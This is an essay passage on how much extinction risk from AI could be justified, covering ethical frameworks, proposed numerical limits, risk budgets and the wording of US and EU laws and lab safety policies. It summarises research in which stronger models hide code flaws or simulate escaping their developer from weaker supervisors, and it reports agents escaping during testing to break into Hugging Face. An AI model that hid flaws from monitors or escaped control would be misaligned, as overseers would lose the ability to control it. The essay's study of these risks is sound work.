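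Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the deaths of everyone now alive are reason enough to act. He also notes that the largest estimates of the future population bring back the problem of Pascal's wager, because even a one-in-10^30 chance of extinction then implies trillions of expected deaths. He is right that the case against a 10 percent risk doesn't depend on counting future people. But when the benefits to people now alive slightly exceed the danger to them, as in the cancer example, counting future people can determine whether the risk is justified.

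### A gamble or a lottery

A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million. A critic of Bostrom's model asked whether the two are equally bad. In the first case, a launch has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone a much longer life. In the second, the launch is certain to kill a randomly chosen 1 percent of people and gives the rest the longer life. Each person has the same prospects in both cases, so Bostrom's formula gives them the same score.

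The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the lottery, since the lottery always leaves survivors who can have children. The lottery is plainly horrible, so if the gamble is worse, a developer can't defend it by pointing to the longer lives.

Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance. He added that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The lottery produces extremely unequal outcomes, whereas the gamble leaves either everybody alive or everybody dead.

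Bostrom's first point is fair, because much of the horror comes from imagining somebody picking out 80 million victims. We feel differently about deaths that are a side effect of something useful. According to TU Delft, about 650 of the Netherlands' 17 million people die in traffic each year, and hardly anyone wants to ban cars. But that is about one person in 26,000, and the lottery kills one in 100. Few people would accept a new kind of car that killed one person in 100, even as a side effect. The comparison with the lottery shows how large a 1 percent risk is, but it doesn't show that taking one is as bad as mass murder. The criminal law would also distinguish between them, because someone who ran the lottery would kill people knowingly, while someone who took the gamble would at most be reckless.

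### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

Some regulators treat one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people. They use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how often a plant is expected to have an accident that kills at least *N* people. The curve should stay below a limit line, which TU Delft gives as

*F* ≤ *C* / *N*^α

where *F* is the yearly chance of an accident that kills *N* or more, *C* is the highest acceptable chance of one that kills at least one person, and α sets how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times less likely.

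The Netherlands uses a *C* of one in 1,000 and an α of 2 for its dangerous plants. For eight billion deaths, these values give 0.001 / (8 × 10^9)^2, or about one in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10^22) a year.

HSE uses a single point instead. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above one in 5,000 a year. That is at least 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same minimum used earlier in structure B. The table extends this point to other death tolls with an α of 1.

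| Limit line | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch line, α = 2 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion | 1 in 64 sextillion |
| Same *C*, but α = 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 trillion |
| British point, extended with α = 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |

No safety argument for a new technology could support the Dutch figure, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger than that figure. Applying the line to extinction also uses it well outside its purpose. HSE based its criterion on the danger from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that regulators' upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and questions the merits of the Dutch limit because it is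 so restrictive. Even in the Netherlands, officials may approve a plant that exceeds the line if they can justify the decision.

The usual reason for a steep line also seems unlikely to apply to extinction. TU Delft says the reason is public aversion to large numbers of deaths. A disaster that kills 1,000 people at once can shock a nation in a way that 1,000 separate accidents do not, but after extinction nobody would be left to feel the shock. A special penalty for killing everyone therefore needs another basis, such as the loss of future generations or the impossibility of recovering. Someone who rejects those reasons should prefer an α of 1, which treats each expected death equally. Even with that α, a 1 percent chance of extinction is far above the limit.

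HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". Extinction is an obvious candidate. Taken literally, though, that view would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of causing extinction, and HSE gives no test for which consequences are that extreme.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Many philosophers distrust adding up harms to different people. According to contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and small complaints can't combine to outweigh a large one. So if we can either save Ann's life or spare a million people a mild headache, we should save Ann.

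Contractualism gives little weight to the 10^16 people who might live in the future. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe Scanlon as the most notable philosopher who gives merely possible people no weight. Even if future people may object, Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that each of them typically has only an extremely weak claim to efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Contractualists who object to a risk of extinction therefore have to rely mainly on the complaints of people alive now.

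Johann Frick's ex ante contractualism judges the strength of each person's complaint about a risk by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyzes one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child. Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children will die, because it gives each child better prospects.

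A developer could make the same argument. If launching his system raises everyone's life expectancy, nobody has a complaint based on their own prospects. But Bostrom's figure is an average, so it doesn't show that everyone gains. Someone with 60 years left who would never get the new medicine loses 0.6 expected years from a 1 percent risk and gains nothing.

Her complaint might still be outweighed. Suppose a launch is the only way to save one dying patient, who would then live another 40 years. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, nobody else loses more than about ten months of expected life, while the patient gains almost 40 years. If only the strongest individual claim matters, the developer should risk eight billion lives to save one. This is a serious problem for contractualism as a complete guide to extinction risk. A contractualist could reply that the patient has no right to be saved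 by endangering others. That seems correct, but it requires a separate rule about endangering people, which comparing the sizes of their claims doesn't provide.

Rüger has a different objection to Frick's approach. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the people inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her, because losing her life is much worse than being disfigured. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should therefore let someone die, and Rüger doesn't see why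 making the boxes opaque should make that right.

Rüger's objection has less force against a risk of extinction, because everyone would die together, so the uncertainty doesn't hide one unlucky victim among many survivors. But a finished AI system might already have goals that would lead it to kill everyone, in which case the "1 percent" describes only the developer's ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount complaints only for objective chance, not for our own ignorance. On that view, the developer apparently can't tell people that their complaint is only 1 percent as strong as a complaint against certain death.

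People often justify everyday risks partly by promising to compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's approach can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. After extinction, nobody could pay or be paid, so a developer would have to compensate people in advance. At Jones's figure of about $100,000 for a 1 percent chance of death, paying every American would cost about $34 trillion, and Americans are only 4 percent of the people at risk.

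Judging such a risk seems to require both adding up the harm across people and comparing individual complaints. When we add up the harm, a one-in-a-million risk to everyone is too much to take for the sake of one patient. Comparing individual complaints protects people who would bear the danger without benefiting. Engineers already combine the two ideas. In a method TU Delft describes for Dutch flood defenses, they calculate one limit from the danger to each person, another from the number who might die together, and a third from costs, then apply the strictest.

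### Consent when nobody can opt out

A mountaineer may face a 1 percent chance of death in a year, and we don't usually think anyone has wronged him. Dutch flood engineers set limits that depend on whether people choose a risk and how much they benefit from it. Their limits are one in 100 a year for mountain climbing, one in 10,000 for driving, and one in 100,000 for flooding, which people don't choose. A developer who could show that everyone had agreed to a 1 percent risk would be in a much stronger position than one who imposed it.

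It is hard to see how he could show that. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström discusses, argues that informed consent requires a right to opt out. A patient can refuse an operation and go home, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction, because nowhere on the planet would be safe. Giving everyone a veto would make any large project impossible, since someone would always object, but without a veto some people face a danger they rejected.

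Häggström concludes that developers need democratic approval, and that medical consent is the wrong model. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. An election in one country wouldn't be enough, because most of the people in danger live elsewhere. Even if 51 percent of the world agreed, about 3.9 billion people would not have, including many children too young to vote.

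Collective approval is still worth having. Governments build roads and power stations without unanimous consent, and those who lose the vote can usually accept the result because they benefit from the political system and may win the next vote. If the risk is extinction, there may be no next vote, so a bare majority seems too little. It would be much harder to object if large majorities in many countries approved a system that improved nearly everyone's prospects.

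Some people would refuse the launch even though they stand to gain from it. The developer can tell them that it was a good bet for them, as Frick would tell the children's families. That answers a complaint about their prospects, but not the complaint that he decided for them. Surgeons need a patient's consent for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because refusing the launch also decides for others, including patients who would die without it. Since one side must lose, the people who refuse can't claim a veto. They can reasonably demand that someone other than the developer decide, and that the developer first take every reasonable step to reduce the risk.

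## Should there be a fixed limit on extinction risk?

A limit set in advance is one way to take the decision out of the developer's hands. Under structures A, B and C, a large enough claimed benefit can justify almost any chance of extinction. On Bostrom's simplest figures, for example, a launch is worthwhile for people now alive at any risk below about 97 percent. With an upper limit *L*, taking the risk would be unjustifiable whenever *p* is above *L*, however large *b* is.

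A fixed limit is a level of risk above which a developer may not rely on his system's benefits to justify it. It is the counterpart of the minimum in structure A, below which he doesn't have to defend those benefits. The limits people have suggested differ by a factor of millions.

### Two percent for the answers

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that curiosity was largely why he didn't want to ban systems like ChatGPT. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what the true quantum theory of gravity is and what came before the Big Bang. He confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

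With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson arrived at the 2 percent figure by introspection, and it applies to one particular benefit. Someone might accept a 2 percent risk for knowledge and a 10 percent risk for an end to aging, so the parameter is a true limit only if no other benefit is worth a greater risk. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the chance of human extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable. He declines to give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

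Some readers took Aaronson's limit as an estimate of the danger. He replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said it was one. But he then gave a probability of about 2 percent, right at his limit, that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He later joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had taken the geometric mean (about 2.2 percent) of the 50 percent his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 percent his other friends might.

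### A reactor and an asteroid

Stuart Russell would allow far less. He reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). In pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in December 2025, he instead compared the risk from AI with the background risk from asteroids. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he thought humanity would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year.

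Both steps of the reactor argument are open to question. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, a thousand times higher than the limit Russell starts from. Russell then lowers his limit by a surprisingly small factor, only 10 to 100, to get from a meltdown to extinction. If a meltdown would kill 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many. If every expected death counts equally, the limit for extinction should be a million times lower than his limit for a meltdown, or one in ten trillion a year.

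The asteroid argument doesn't show that people would agree to add a danger of the same size to one they already live with. The argument also depends on which dangers count as background. Aaronson thought that even before AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was far above 2 percent, because of nuclear war, climate change and other threats. Spread over a hundred years, 2 percent is one in 5,000 a year, or 20,000 times Russell's figure. A developer could cite that background to defend a much larger risk, though people already in so much danger have more reason to avoid adding to it.

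### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark, one of Engels's coauthors, has promoted the "Compton constant," the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. It estimates the risk but doesn't set a limit on it, though the two are easy to confuse. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark calculated a probability of 90 percent and wants every company building such a system to do its own calculation. He hopes that an agreed figure would create the political will for global safety rules.

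Engels and colleagues took a step toward such a calculation by having language models play four games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one tries to find it. In another, the stronger model plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The researchers then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on a rating scale borrowed from chess, even with the best number of intermediate models between the two. They estimated 9.4 percent for the escape game, 10 percent for the hidden flaws, 13.5 percent for Mafia, a party game about deception, and 51.7 percent for judging a debate, where guessing would be right half the time.

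These results give reason to doubt that weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones, but they are weak evidence for any particular chance of losing control of a real system. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and acknowledge that simulating an escape is very different from escaping.

A company that knew its Compton constant would still have to decide how low that number should be. One candidate is three in a million, the limit that the constant's namesake, Arthur Compton, reportedly set for the first atomic bomb test. However, Engels and colleagues give his figure as three in 100,000, and The Guardian gives it as one in three million.

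| Proposed or reported limit | What it applies to | Expected deaths at the limit, with 8 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Aaronson) | The whole bargain | 160 million |
| 3 in a million (Compton, reportedly) | One bomb test | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell) | One year | 80 |
| 1 in a billion (Russell's stricter figure) | One year | 8 |

Aaronson's figure is 2 million to 20 million times Russell's, partly because Russell's is an annual risk. But a risk of one in 100 million a year adds up to only one in a million over a century, and Aaronson's 2 percent is still 20,000 times that.

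The choice between these limits hardly matters to people who think the danger is large, because their estimates exceed both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). That is more than five times Aaronson's limit and, spread over ten years, about a million times Russell's. The choice matters much more at the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100, which is well within Aaronson's limit but about 5,000 times Russell's. We can't directly apply any numerical limit to a warning like AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's that there is a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

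### Why forbid it at any price?

One argument for a limit is that some outcomes are too terrible to gamble on. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who always followed it would hardly dare to cross a street, so the philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense only under special conditions. Stephen Gardiner used those conditions in a 2006 defense of precaution. On his account, maximin is reasonable when:

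- people have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could turn out unacceptably badly;
- the bad outcomes are realistic, and not just conceivable.

Extinction from AI meets the third condition, and the disagreement over estimates largely meets the first. The fourth requires a credible mechanism, which excludes far-fetched scenarios such as a dropped pencil destroying the world. The second is the hardest to meet, because even if a healthy, comfortable person might care little about becoming richer, a dying patient would care very much about a cure. The cautious option may not guarantee much either. If a nuclear war could kill everyone while people wait for safer AI, waiting and launching have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

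Gardiner's argument also doesn't yield a number. It applies when nobody can estimate the probability, and a limit of 2 percent is no use without an estimate. A rule could combine the two by forbidding a launch until the developer can support an estimate, and then applying the limit to that estimate.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too, so a rule against every risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing. He defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harms, under which regulators should take special care even without reliable probabilities, much as homeowners buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss. Regulators should still consider a precaution's cost and any new dangers it creates.

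Suppose regulators count each expected death from extinction ten times. A 1 percent risk of extinction then counts as 800 million deaths instead of 80 million, so saving 100 million lives no longer justifies it. But saving a billion lives still does, so weighting deaths this way doesn't create a fixed limit.

The philosopher Hans Jonas came closer to an absolute prohibition. He argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity. A strict version of that idea ranks avoiding extinction above every other good. Cures and wealth would then matter only between options with exactly the same chance of extinction. Two options almost never have that, and a difference of one in 10^30 would be enough to reject a cure for cancer. The ranking could also require a dangerous launch, if the launch lowered the total chance of extinction from 12 to 11 percent.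 A limit is a compromise with this view, because it gives avoiding extinction absolute priority only when the risk is above *L*.

The more persuasive argument for a limit is that a developer can always claim a larger benefit. If jurors doubt that people will live 1,400 years, he can suggest 40,000. Under a limit, exaggerating the benefit doesn't help him if the risk is above the limit. He could still understate the risk, so the limit works only if he has to prove that the risk is below it. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell wrote that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release.

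### When refusing is also dangerous

The limit can't be zero, since every act has some chance of leading to catastrophe. Häggström mentions the wrong turn in Sarajevo that helped to start the First World War. Even a very low limit fails if it applies to each person separately. If eight billion people each created an independent one-in-100-million chance of extinction every year, humanity would almost certainly be gone within a year.

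Refusing a technology can be dangerous too. Aaronson thinks the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, believing they were saving the world, made it more expensive and increased reliance on fossil fuels, which helped cause today's climate crisis. He also thought AI might be at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it.

Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 5 percent without superintelligence. Launching a superintelligent system would carry a 3 percent risk of causing extinction but cut the risk from other dangers to 1 percent. The total risk with the launch would be 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4 percent. A 2 percent limit on the risk from AI would forbid this launch, although people would be safer with it. A 2 percent limit on *all* extinction risk would forbid both options, so it would need a further rule to choose the option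 with the lowest total risk when none meets the limit. People should also compare the launch with waiting for a safer system, which might have a lower total risk.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that people bet everything on one option when they refuse a technology, not when they pursue it. The reader thought that people can pursue a technology gradually and study its dangers along the way, while refusal is absolute. But refusal can also be partial, since a government can delay one kind of system and allow others. It can also change its mind, which is impossible after an extinction.

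Another objection is that a limit can forbid the better of two gambles. Suppose one system has a 1.9 percent chance of killing everyone, and another has a 2.1 percent chance but would save a billion more lives. The second carries only 16 million more expected deaths, yet a 2 percent limit allows the first and forbids the second. If both figures were certain, this would be a serious mistake. In practice, nobody can tell a 1.9 percent risk from a 2.1 percent one, and the extra billion lives would probably be the developer's own estimate. Supporters of a limit still have to accept that it will sometimes forbid a launch that would have been worth the risk.

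### Thirty-five releases

Suppose regulators adopted Aaronson's 2 percent and applied it to each new model. Häggström points out that if OpenAI may take that risk with GPT-5, it may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its rivals may do the same. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is

(1 − 0.02)^*n*

which is 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35. Engels and colleagues use the same formula for repeated attempts to keep AI under control. They call the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half the "control half life". At one release a month and a 2 percent risk each time, it is a little under three years. Releasing models half as often would double it.

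The total risk is smaller if the individual risks aren't independent, as with the engineer whose system was probably harmless no matter how often she ran it. It would also stay low if companies learned quickly. If each release carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 2 percent, the total would never reach 4 percent. But developers would need evidence that their risks were correlated or falling.

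Someone who approves each release because its own risk is only 2 percent is following a plan that had, at the start, a 51 percent chance of killing everyone within 35 releases. After 34 safe releases, the risk from the next one is still only 2 percent, so a limit on the total has to count the risks that people have already taken and survived.

The limit is meant to rule out a plan that nobody would have accepted at the start. It can't do that if the count returns to zero after each success, so the count has to include past risks, even though they can't hurt anybody now and including them may look like the sunk cost fallacy.

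### A model, a company, a year or the whole transition

Freitas Groff (2023) observes in *AI Reference Classes* that some risks are better measured per year and others per event. An asteroid could hit in any year, but much of the danger from a superintelligence might come at its launch. The table divides a total risk of 2 percent equally by model, by company or by year, assuming 35 models, five companies and twenty years.

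| What the limit applies to | Limit for each | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,700 | More models mean more total risk, and a model can be dangerous before its release |
| A company | 0.4% | Each new company adds to the total |
| A year | 0.1% | A single launch might carry most of the danger |
| The whole transition | 2% | Somebody has to divide it |

A limit that applied only to releases would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they escaped during testing. A limit per company would let an owner double the risk he is allowed to impose by splitting the business in two. A yearly limit suits a danger that continues after launch. Whitworth reports that Russell compares superintelligence to a plane that takes off with the whole world aboard and never lands.

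The best limit would cover the total risk from the whole transition, because people can die only once and it makes no difference to them which model kills them or in which year. The total should also include the risk in the years after each launch. Otherwise a system could pass because it was safe for its first year, even if the risk kept accumulating for a century.

### Sharing a risk budget

Companies would have to share a limit on total risk. Equal shares would be simple, but they would reward people for founding more companies. If shares were first come, first served, companies would race to launch. An auction would give shares to whoever could pay the most, and the people at risk might receive none of the money.

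It would be better to choose the projects that together do the most good within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and three developers apply, each with a system that would bring benefits only if launched.

| System | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 0.8% | 64 million | 90 million |
| Cancer | 0.4% | 32 million | 60 million |
| Vaccines | 0.3% | 24 million | 40 million |

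Each system passes a balancing test by itself, and so do all three together, but their combined risk is about 1.5 percent. The best choice within the budget is to allow the cancer and vaccine systems, for an expected net gain of 44 million lives. This means forbidding the longevity system and giving up its smaller expected net gain of 26 million. But if its developer has exaggerated the benefit tenfold, launching it would bring an expected net loss of 55 million lives.

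A regulator can only estimate how much of the risk budget a release has used, whereas it could measure carbon emissions. Every applicant has a reason to give a low estimate, so people with no stake in the projects should make the estimates and divide the budget.

The limit on total risk also needs to be low enough to protect people and high enough that someone could prove they had met it. Aaronson's limit of 2 percent would allow 160 million expected deaths. It would be very hard to prove that anyone had met Russell's limit of one in 100 million, because the safety argument itself might be wrong. For now, Russell's limit would amount to a ban. He would probably accept that, since he compares AI to a plane that nobody should board without being absolutely sure it is safe.

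A workable limit probably lies between the two, and governments should set it before any developer has finished a system and promised cures. Developers who stay below the limit would still have to show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no safer alternative would provide the same benefits. In the example, the cancer and vaccine systems leave 0.3 percentage points of the budget unused. This would not justify approving another vaccine system with a 0.3 percent risk if waiting a year would cut its risk to 0.1 percent and few people would die because of the delay.

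## How do AI laws and company policies word the test?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe sets a numerical limit on the chance of a catastrophe. These laws and the leading companies' safety policies use words such as "material" and "acceptable" instead. Legislators in two states proposed "unreasonable", the word English courts apply to recklessness, but neither state kept it.

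### From "unreasonable" to "material"

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon. Courts would have had to decide which risks were reasonable, and developers could have pointed to their models' benefits. The bill was therefore close to structure C, except that it applied only to very severe harms.

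Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The bill that followed, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a kind the act lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

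This definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability, and it has no higher category for a risk of killing everyone. Under it, a model that was certain to kill 40 people and hurt nobody else would not pose a catastrophic risk, while one with a modest chance of killing 51 might.

The word "material" determines how likely the harm must be. In a 1988 case about investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a small chance of killing millions could be material even if the same chance of killing 51 people was not, as in structure B. But the definition already states how severe the harm must be, so "material" may refer only to probability, like "likelihood" in the proposed crime of ecocide. Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for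 Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, thinks "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

Unlike a law against recklessness, SB 53 also defines which risks count without including a test of whether they are justified. A company that creates a catastrophic risk may still release its model, and it never has to show that the benefits justify the risk. If it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must write, implement and publish a framework describing how it manages such risks, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

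New York came closer to keeping the stronger test. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was removed during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The version Hochul first signed still required developers to put safeguards against unreasonable risks in place before deployment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, which aligned several key definitions with California's. Large developers must have a framework and review it every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

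The final New York law and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois act also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of the other two states. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the same definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

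The two states' legislators may have had good reason to drop "unreasonable", since a company could hardly know in advance what a court would consider reasonable. Robinson finds the same problem in the Model Penal Code. But dropping the word also removed the only part of these bills that would have held a developer responsible for a risk it had disclosed.

### Who can stop a launch?

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to go beyond disclosure by requiring independent safety tests of the most powerful models and letting the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The risks it listed included biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

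Anthropic also wanted any federal override of state laws to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The effect of this power would depend on what counts as posing a catastrophic risk. If the government could block only models that were likely to cause a catastrophe, it would have to allow one with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If a "material" risk were enough, as in the state definitions, it could probably block that model. Under either standard, the developer would lose the right to make the final decision about a launch, which it has under the three state laws.

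### Acceptable to whom?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the only one of these public texts that requires the companies that sign it to decide whether a risk is too large. They must write down criteria for accepting "systemic" risks, the code's term for the most serious ones, then judge each model by those criteria and decide "whether or not to proceed". Yoshua Bengio, whose 20 percent estimate appeared at the start, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

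The companies choose the criteria themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that they must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. A company therefore can't accept more risk just because a finished model looks profitable. It is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

This gives the code an upper limit, which structures A, B and C lack, and sets it before anyone can promise a benefit such as a cure. But the commitment on accepting risk doesn't specify how low the limit should be, so two companies could accept risks that differ by a factor of a thousand and both comply. A company could also consider expected benefits when choosing its limit, but not afterwards.

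### Capability levels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't state an acceptable probability of catastrophe in their safety policies either. All three rely on capability levels, which describe what a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers can check whether a model has that ability, but they can't measure the chance that someone will use the model to kill a million people.

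A capability level works much like the minimum in structure A. The company does not have to justify anything if its model falls below that level. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Once a model reaches a level, the company has to judge how much risk remains after its safeguards, which again means considering how probable the harm is.

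OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The company's leaders decide what is sufficient on the advice of an internal safety group, which considers the model's abilities, the possible harms, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. The list does not include benefits, so a model's potential to help cure a disease, for example, should not count in favor of weaker safeguards.

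OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk", OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than the usual argument that others will do it anyway. The policy would not excuse a second launch that raised the total risk from 40 to 52 percent, as in the earlier example.

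In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators in California and Europe. Under this framework, the company considers the "scale and probability of harm" that remains after safeguards and does not deploy a model whose risk is above "acceptable levels". Together, these phrases amount to the reverse of structure B, because the company stops when probability and severity combined exceed a limit, though the limit has no stated number. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on the company, at least about what the model can do.

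### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's strictest rule applies when a model reaches its "Critical" level. The company's 2025 framework then tells it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and continued the rest.

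Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule, since the halt was meant to last only until adequate safeguards existed. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the rule stopped anything the company wanted to do. A prohibition that its author can lift by writing a new standard, even a good one, is much weaker than a fixed limit.

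### Benefits and rivals

Google DeepMind gives more weight to benefits and to rivals' models. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and poorly protected, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may accept weaker security for a model's weights if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It says safeguards should be proportionate to the danger, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

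Its list of factors for misuse also includes how often similar harms have happened before and how bad they were. That makes sense for fraud or hacking, but a catastrophe without precedent has a historical rate of zero, which is no evidence that the next model is safe.

The framework is stricter in one respect about models that might automate AI research, the capability it links most closely to losing control. For judging whether the safeguards on deploying such a model are good enough, the framework does not list rivals' models or the historical rate as considerations. The company may still compare its security with its rivals' security.

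Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most explicit balancing test of the three. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that must explain whether, and why, it believes the risks of its models "are justified by corresponding benefits". The policy aims to ensure that the benefits exceed the costs for the world at large, so the company's own profits should not count. In the symbols used earlier, *b* must be greater than *p* × *s*. This is stricter than the criminal test, which covers only gross deviations.

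Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to pause even if other developers continued. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

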